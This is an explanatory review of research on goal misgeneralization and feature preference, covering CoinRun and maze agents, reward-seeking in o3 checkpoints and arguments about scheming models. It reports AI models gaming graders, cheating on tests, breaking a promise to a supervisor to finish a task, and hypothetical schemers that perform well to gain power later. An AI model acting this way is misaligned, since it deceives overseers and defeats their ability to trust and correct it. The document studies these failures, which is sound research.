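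The table suggests that a model could fail here without making any training errors by answering X for anything that is either Spanish or code. Examples of all four combinations would rule that out, but such examples may be hard to find when the two features nearly always occur together.

### Where the ratings fail

When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that used neither. It gave the same label to nearly every passage and was no more accurate than chance. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. A rating difference near zero therefore doesn't mean the model will weigh the two features equally.

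For some pairs of features, which one the model learned also depended on which values occurred together. When one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood. It learned confidence instead when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. A similar reversal occurred with sycophancy and hedging. Giving each feature a single strength can't explain these reversals, because changing which values occur together wouldn't change which feature is stronger.

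These reversals occurred almost entirely in fine-tuning, as we would expect from the calculation for probes. With the opposite pairing, the probe's direction becomes **u** − **v** and the conflict examples lie at *h*₀ ± ½(**u** + **v**), so the size of the score is still ½(|**u**|² − |**v**|²). The reversals usually involved features whose activation differences were correlated, but many correlated pairs showed no reversal, and the author found no rule that predicted the reversals.

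Contests were also less predictable when the author extended the design from two correlated features to six. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less well, and the result depended on which layer the probe read. Pairwise ratings don't show whether several weak features can together outweigh a strong one, as three features outweighed colour in the earlier example with Adam.

The author thinks the study's overall story is about 80% likely to be right, but also thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An AI system ran most of the experiments. The author reviewed its reports and checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail, and was most worried about how the passages were generated. The central claim seems safer than the details. Lovering and colleagues had already found, using different models and a different measure, that a feature's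 ease of extraction predicts its use, but the 12.7-nat threshold has no similar independent support.

### Ambiguity in ordinary fine-tuning data

In these contests, each training example contains both features or neither. A feature can also matter when it appears in very few examples. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which certain actors' names appeared with only one label. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier mislabeled every test review containing a name that had appeared only with the opposite label. Names in just 0.1% of the training reviews also had a significant effect.

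Gradient starvation would lead us to expect the opposite, since every review expresses a sentiment and few contain the name. But sentiment takes some interpretation, so a classifier will misjudge some reviews. Relying on the name, which always indicates the correct label when it appears, could still reduce the loss on those reviews.

Fine-tuning data can also fit both a narrow rule and a much broader one. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The data fit both a rule about bird names and a rule of answering as someone in the 19th century would. The model behaved as if it had learned the broader rule, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A description-length account could explain this if pretraining had already taught the model to imitate 19th-century writing,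 so that switching to that style took less new information than learning a list of names. The result doesn't test this explanation.

The unintended pattern may also come from the people who wrote the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The model then shifted to the right on unrelated political topics. When a method limited how far training could strengthen such patterns, the shift shrank by more than half and the financial advice improved.

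Commercial models show signs of similar problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined models after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If the examples of one behaviour share a style, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever it sees that style. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

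The researchers built a search program that combines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that cause the worst failures. It found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Because the program looks for failures, its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, so most of the failures didn't depend on one exact phrasing.

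The link to training data is an inference for the commercial models, because their developers have not released the data. Murray and colleagues could check it in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. They traced several failures to patterns in the supervised fine-tuning examples. The model still showed those patterns after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

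## Agents trained by reinforcement learning when two goals coincide

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Nobody labels the correct action. The training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

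Goals can be confounded in the same way as features. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals. A level with the coin somewhere else is a conflict example.

The agent's behaviour also affects its training data. A classifier sees the same images no matter how it answers, but an agent sees only the situations its actions lead to. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level gets no reward, but it has to touch the coin sometimes to learn that the coin matters.

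A classifier responds to a conflict example with a single label, whereas an agent makes a long series of moves from which an observer has to infer its goal. If the agent falls into a pit, the observer learns little about where it was heading. Goal misgeneralization therefore refers to the competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In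 the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same.

The coin did have some influence on the agents. An agent that ignored the coin would still touch it sometimes by chance, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one.

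The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, so even a small loss was enough to change which goal the agent learned. Small numbers of conflict examples had a similarly large effect on language models, though in CoinRun 2% may still have been a large number of levels.

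Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy goal can be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, or because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. Running right has both properties, since the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin and can make progress with every step. The CoinRun experiment didn't vary the two separately, so it can't show which one mattered.

### Telling a wrong goal from a failure of skill

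To make the idea of competent pursuit precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is pursuing some goal *R*, and the probability of the path is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is the weight given to each possible goal beforehand and the sum runs over all of them. In the other, the agent follows some fixed rule without a goal, which gives a corresponding probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev.

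The definition was tested in a small grid maze with four moves, where every accessible square was treated as a possible goal. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits the path better.

| What the policy does | Misfit if it has a goal | Misfit if it has none | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the original maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
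| Gets stuck after its starting position changes | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly classifies the second policy as goal-directed and the third as a failure of skill. But it requires a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues note that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, they proposed a goal that would explain the behaviour and looked for evidence against it. One rival explanation was that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level.

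### Different proxies in two parts of one agent

The wall explanation was right for only one of the agent's two parts. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that uses an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation, and training uses these estimates to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected.

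The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor carried on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. If it had been seeking the place where the critic's estimate peaked, it would have stopped there or turned back.

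The same reward therefore produced two different proxies, moving right in the actor and being next to the wall in the critic. This may be because the actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right is nearly always correct, while the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and being next to the wall is a good sign of that.

This makes it harder to say what "the agent's goal" is. The critic doesn't choose actions, so the finished agent moves right, but if training continued in new levels, the critic's estimates would affect what the actor learned next. Moving right is also such a simple rule that it could as well be called a habit. The agent passes through the wall, which rules out wall-seeking but doesn't show that it represents any destination.

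### Cheese, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese.

In the next experiment, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right of the training mazes, and the region's size varied from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved performance when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. This is surprising because an agent that stopped in the corner would miss the cheese in most training mazes with a larger region, whereas in CoinRun changing 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference.

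The two changes don't separate the goals equally well, however. When a randomly placed coin is far from the end of the level, running right fails completely. When the cheese is always near the corner, the rule "go to the corner" can fail, but "go towards the corner, then look for cheese" would earn full reward in every training maze. That rule would fail only when the cheese was somewhere else.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the upper right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing their activations they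 could partly redirect the mouse. The network was therefore relying on the cheese's position even though it often went to the corner, so neither goal alone describes its behavior well.

A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. In another of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys limited how much reward the agent could earn. In the test mazes, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

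Keys and rewards did not coincide perfectly in training, because collecting a key earned nothing until the agent opened a chest. Collecting keys was still a good enough proxy for earning rewards, probably because finding a key was the hard part and happened before every reward.

### A colour preference traced to one channel

Langosco and colleagues also tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This looks like the preference for colour that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers.

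In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades.

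They therefore drew new objects in pure colours that stayed visible, and used small five-by-five mazes without dead ends. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, so they could repeat the experiment many times. Only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on, varied between runs.

Of the first 100 agents, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. The shapes hadn't changed, so a general preference for colour over shape couldn't explain both results.

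The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Same shape as the training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible | yes |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | no |
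| Red line | visible | invisible | yes |
| Green line | invisible | visible | yes |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that uses only green can't see the line and goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both, and they differ only in shape in the green channel. If it goes to the line, that looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses only red would do the reverse.

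To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

That is good evidence that the choice of channel matters, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to detect the shape. The results for red and green were also less symmetrical on textured backgrounds. The researchers suggest this was because the textures contained different amounts of each colour, and the results were much more alike on a black background.

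### Rare agents from the same training

Because the red and green channels were equally useful, small differences at the start of training could determine which one an agent used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer effects of the random seed by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

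Only one of the 512 agents, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. It chose the object with the right colour and the wrong shape, as the agent in the original experiment had. A yellow line lacks only the blue channel, so an agent relying on red or green would see it as clearly as a white one. The rarity of Agent-439's preference therefore fits the channel explanation if few agents relied on blue. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only one channel.

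The frequency of such agents is very uncertain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. The researchers also searched many comparisons for unusual agents, which made them more likely to find some. The result still shows that two agents with the same training procedure and similar skill can pursue different objects, so testing one wouldn't reveal what the other does.

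A larger set of experiments suggests that the agents' preferences aren't entirely arbitrary. Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training pipelines in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The agents learned one or more tasks in sequence and were then evaluated in over 250 new environments. Brown and Young found that salient features drive generalisation, which resembles the effect of feature strength in classifiers. This finding is compatible with the maze results because red and green were about equally strong in the maze.

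### Choosing levels where the goals diverge

The two goals may conflict in so few of the generated levels that those levels hardly affect the agent's average reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret, the best possible reward minus the reward it gets, is highest.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is in the corner in 99.9% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner gets nothing in the rest, so its average reward is 0.999, compared with 1 for an agent that goes to the cheese. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 1% of the best average reward, it could produce either agent.

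Minimax regret training minimizes a policy's regret on the worst mixture of levels an imaginary opponent could choose, instead of its average regret. Against a corner-seeking agent, the opponent would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. That agent would then have a regret of 1, while a cheese-seeking agent would have a regret of 0, so a tolerance of 1% excludes the corner-seeker.

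Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. Training that comes close to the highest average reward can still produce an agent with the proxy goal, but training that comes close to the minimax regret cannot. In their grid-world experiments, methods that favoured high-regret levels were more robust to goal misgeneralization than ordinary random sampling of levels, though these methods did not always find the minimax solution.

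Regret is hard to calculate in practice because it depends on the best possible reward on a level, which the trainer usually has to estimate. The method also can't help if the generator never produces a level where the goals diverge, because the opponent can only choose from the levels it is given. Even when the opponent does choose such a level, the reward there has to be correct, so someone still has to decide that the agent should get points for reaching the cheese and not the corner.

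### When the competing goal is the reward itself

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. An automated grader, such as a set of software tests or another model, scores each output, and the score is the reward. The intended goal is to do what the user or developer wants, but a model could also learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a model with the intended goal can behave identically.

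The remedies that work for coins and cheese don't work for a model that seeks reward by predicting the grader. An agent that always runs right loses reward when a designer moves the coin, but a model that predicts the grader correctly never loses reward, however varied the training environments are, so minimax regret training has no regret to reduce. When the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model gets more reward than one that does what the developer intended.

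Reward-seeking is also hard to test for with a prompt. In one example, an experimenter asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. A copy of the model saved late in training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But capable models can recognise such a conflict as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

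Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader before testing it. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents, such as articles and style guides, that presented a chosen claim as true. Some documents described the grader as favouring one style of Python code, such as building a list with a comprehension (a compact expression). Others described users or OpenAI's leadership as favouring the alternative, an explicit loop. The documents didn't show AI models following either preference, because the model could have simply copied that behaviour.

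A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences swapped. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* prefers *f* and *D* prefers the alternative − rate of *f* when *G* prefers the alternative and *D* prefers *f*.

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. A model that uses comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero, because the habit affects both copies equally.

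The researchers included the opposing party because an earlier version of the test had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law favored comprehensions. The model switched to comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership would support the law. A model whose goal is to please users could likewise infer their wishes from the grader's. Telling the model that users and the grader disagree rules out this explanation for following the grader.

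### Promises that depended on the grader

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for more reward. That training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less for a version of Kimi K2.5, which, according to Redwood, was also the weaker cheater.

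The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against the other parties, though the strength of this trend varied. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents.

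Coding style has no right answer, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish without the tool. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership favoured honesty, and the other favoured task completion.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Gap |
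|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. Believing that the grader favoured completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The ones in which the grader valued honesty made it keep its promises, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after seeing either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect this is because both sets brought honesty to the model's attention.

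These results are fairly strong evidence that the late checkpoint relied on its beliefs about the grader, because changing those beliefs changed its behaviour. They don't show why it followed the grader. A model might value a high score for its own sake or pursue it to avoid further changes to some other goal, and both count as reward-seeking in this test. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them.

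The checkpoints also differ from the o3 model that OpenAI released, which was trained further. It is unclear whether other models develop the same tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a small project begun during a training course. The difference could come from the amount or kind of reinforcement learning, or the documents may have affected Olmo differently.

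Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the model represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward. On its own, this shows only that the information can be decoded from its activations. But when Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so it was relying on that representation.

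### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agent learn the intended goal. However, *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Arguments about which traits training favours have so far been mostly qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model's behaviour. They tested it on reinforcement learning pipelines, and intend researchers to use such measurements as a common way to compare and test the qualitative arguments.

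A simplified calculation, not taken from either of these works, shows why variety in the training environments could matter. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only when the model tries it. Suppose a model tries reward-seeking in 1 of every 10,000 attempts in every environment. Each environment also has its own trick, which the model tries in 1 of every 100 attempts there and which works nowhere else. Both strategies always earn full reward.

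With one environment, training reinforces the trick 100 times as often as reward-seeking. If the same number of attempts is spread over 1,000 environments, each with its own trick, then each environment gets a thousandth of them, and training reinforces each trick only once in every 100,000 attempts overall. It still reinforces reward-seeking once in every 10,000, because attempts in every environment can reinforce it.

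| Number of environments | Attempts per reinforcement of one trick | Attempts per reinforcement of reward-seeking | Which grows faster at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | The trick |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | The trick |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Reward-seeking |

If reward-seeking were ten times rarer before training, the break-even point would move from 100 environments to 1,000. The break-even points form a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports a similar, roughly straight boundary in its toy model, where enough variety also lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare before training.

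The calculation assumes that practice in one environment fully carries over to the others. If reward-seeking in a coding task did little to encourage it in a conversation, a variety of environments would favor reward-seeking much less. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders in the kinds of task it trained on but not in ordinary chat.

A bigger gap in the argument is that doing what the user asked also works in every environment, at least where the grader is accurate, so variety would favour it over narrow tricks too. If a pretrained model follows the user's request far more often than it thinks about graders, the calculation predicts that following the request will grow faster. Reward-seeking would then need some further advantage, such as graders that reward outputs the user wouldn't want.

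## Do these results predict a proxy goal or the intended one?

Several writers on AI safety have used contests between features to argue that a trained agent will probably end up with a goal its designers did not intend. The argument has three premises:

1. The intended goal and at least one proxy goal earn the same reward in training.
2. When several goals earn the same reward, training favours the most available one.
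3. Some proxy is more available than the intended goal.

If all three premises are true, the agent adopts a proxy. The third requires only one easy proxy, so it becomes more plausible as the list of candidates grows.

In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra imagines objects called "thneebs" that are all red and all the same shape. Most people would identify a new thneeb by its shape, but a network would probably go by colour. Cotra's explanation is that training finds a colour rule more easily, and once a rule gets every training image right, there is little pressure to learn another.

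The essay then extends this to motives. A model that designs drugs might do better whenever it understands more chemistry and physics. If training can produce a drive to understand those subjects more easily than a drive to win human approval, the model may end up with the drive to understand. Cotra doesn't claim that training always produces a proxy goal, and notes that optimists expect the intended goal to be the easy one to find, as redness is in the thneeb example.

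Hubinger (2022) reuses the example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* and says that networks always generalise by colour. This claim is too strong, because swapping the sizes of two features reversed which one a network relied on.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from the same year, suggests that training selects the simplest successful goal by default. The proposed reason is that more weight settings implement a simple goal than a complex one, as with simple rules in classifiers.

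The post illustrates this with CoinRun, comparing "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end". This overstates the complexity of the intended goal, because touching the coin ends the level, so "pick up the coin" is enough by itself. It isn't obvious that "pick up the coin" is more complex than "go to the end of the level". One reply to the post suggests looking instead at the order in which a network learns things, which may matter more than how many weights each goal fixes.

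### Do the two goals earn the same reward?

Real rewards contain mistakes, and a mistake can make the proxy fit the reward better than the intended goal does. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a coding agent whose reward depends partly on how many tests its code passes. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent whose goal is to pass tests earns more reward on it than one whose goal is to write correct code.

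*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which models could score highly by doing something unintended. In most of these settings, every model tested did so at a non-negligible rate. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest.

When pursuing the proxy earns more reward than pursuing the intended goal, the argument no longer depends on its second and third premises. Each mistake in the reward works like a conflict example with the wrong label, and language models have changed which feature they rely on after very few conflict examples. Experiments on perfectly predictive features may therefore understate the risk from flawed rewards. But a mistake affects training only if the model comes across it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without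 cheating in ways that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

Varied training can make pursuing a proxy earn less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run right instead of going to the coin. Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can do well only by understanding exactly what its designers want. Such training would eliminate "run right" and similar proxies, but not reward-seeking, nor a model that does what its designers want only as a means to another end.

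Developers could test the first premise by taking a random sample of training episodes and calculating the reward each goal would earn. A clear difference would count against the premise, but finding none would not prove that the goals always earn the same reward. If developers check 3,000 episodes and find no difference, the rewards could still differ in about 0.1% of episodes, or 1,000 in a run of a million. That could be enough to determine which goal the network learns.

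### Is a goal like a feature?

A classifier's answer depends directly on features of its input, but a goal affects behaviour only in combination with an agent's abilities and its beliefs about what its actions will achieve. The 2022 forum post mentions part of this problem in a footnote. The post's argument about weights applies to policies, and it assumes that simple goals usually allow simple policies.

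Mallen and Shlegeris avoid the problem by defining a motivation very broadly, as any pattern in a model's computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. The result could be long-term power, or just a closing bracket in a line of code. A model can have many motivations at once, and training strengthens those whose actions earn reward. Some may operate only in certain situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that sought to cheat for reward when coding but behaved as intended in chat.

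On this view, the second premise is wrong because training need not favor a single motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that mixtures might still lose out, because a narrow motivation gives no guidance in a new kind of task. Training on that task then strengthens whatever general motivation already leads to good actions. But if developers use only a few methods of calculating reward, one motivation for each method may be enough.

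Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, question whether a network has any goal beyond the patterns in its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Although the classifier's score looks like the system's goal, the system would not blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick strange ones that happen to score well, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating.

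Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots. In the frog's normal surroundings, snapping at either catches the same flies. They answer that there is no precise inner goal to discover, and that a system is aimed at the right thing if it behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet.

This is a good objection to treating "the goal" as a separate part that training fills with content, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A frog in a laboratory will either snap at a moving black pellet or leave it alone, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not it had an inner goal. The second premise can therefore be about behaviour alone: training favours the most available of the behaviour patterns that earn the same reward. Belrose and Pope themselves consider it an open question which patterns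 become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

Researchers could test whether an agent has one dominant goal by measuring how it resolves the same conflict in unrelated kinds of task. If its choices when coding don't predict its choices when giving medical advice, a single goal is a poor description. If altering one internal representation redirected behaviour consistently across many tasks, that would be evidence against Belrose and Pope's view. The channels that track cheese in the maze network are a weak example of such a representation, because changing them only partly redirected the mouse.

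### Is the proxy easier to learn?

Before a language model is trained with rewards, it has already been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, helpfulness and what people want. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) estimates how much of a model such a concept takes up. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

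A capable model will also need these concepts whatever its goal is, so the relevant complexity is that of making an existing concept guide its actions. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, so a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing an average concept over the simplest possible one would take at most 50 extra parameters out of a trillion.

These figures are very rough, but they make it hard to believe that the intended goal would lose because it takes up too much space. They don't show that a trained model will use the concept. RoBERTa could represent linguistic features long before it preferred them, and lying was among the weakest of 37 features even when the lies were blatant. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often changed which feature the model relied on, so the way developers describe a goal may matter more than its complexity.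 Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that intended motivations could start with an advantage because developers draw the model's attention to them, for example in a written specification of how it should behave.

One proxy, "do whatever the grader rewards", is short to state and applies to every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives this generality as a reason to expect models to learn it. Another reason it gives is that a model with this goal doesn't have to work out why reward is useful for some further goal. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists other proxies that are useful in a wide range of tasks, such as knowledge, power and resources.

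Satisfying the grader is a goal that is short to state but may be hard to act on, because the model usually has to guess what the grader will check, whereas the user's request is in the prompt. Hubinger expects training to produce misaligned models but doubts that they would care about the reward signal itself. "Reward" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and either is usually complex to specify in terms of the agent's surroundings. But later checkpoints of o3 increasingly favored what the grader would reward over what the user asked for, so a capable model could evidently infer what the grader would reward on coding tasks.

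The third premise is the easiest to test with existing methods. Before any confounded training, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks that reward only the intended goal, and another on tasks that reward only the proxy. They could then use prequential coding to measure the description length of each goal. A shorter description length for the intended goal would be evidence against the premise for that model and that proxy.

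### Hubinger's case for schemers

Some of the best-known arguments concern a schemer, a model that performs well in training to gain power later. Its final goal can be almost anything, because a model whose goal is gold coins, paperclips or scientific knowledge in the distant future has the same reason to behave well now.

Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexity of its world knowledge, its planning method, and its goal. Every model that performs well needs roughly the same knowledge and planning, so only the goal differs. A model that shares its designers' goal must either specify that goal in full or contain an accurate pointer to it, and both the specification and the pointer become more complex as the goal does. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, and the complexity of the simplest one doesn't depend on what the designers want. If the designers' goal is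 complex enough, the schemer should therefore be simpler.

Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case where the outcome depends on the path training takes. Suppose a model has a crude coin detector and has also learned how its training works. Gradient descent could improve its performance by building a pointer to what the designers want, but each error in the pointer lowers reward and needs correcting. Hubinger compares this with a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. Gradient descent could instead extend the model's goal of getting coins into the distant future. The model would then work out that it should do what the designers want for now. Hubinger thinks the second path is shorter and raises reward faster.

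Neither argument follows from the results on colour and shape. Networks rely on colour because it predicts the label and is easy to use. A schemer performs well because it reasons about its training, so its final goal need not predict reward at all. The experiments can support the general claim that when several solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the designer's intention determines which one the network learns, but they do not measure how easily training could lead to scheming.

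A comment on *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that the path of training favours the intended goal, because an aligned model has to understand that goal and point to it, while a schemer needs a long-term goal and an understanding of its own situation by about the time it understands the intended goal. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default in transformative AI below 1%.

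Pretraining affects both sides of this dispute, because internet text teaches a model both what people want and how developers train models. A model probably still lacks a long-term goal when reinforcement learning starts, so researchers could test successive checkpoints for signs of one. If models consistently followed the intended goal before any such sign appeared, that would count against Hubinger's path argument.

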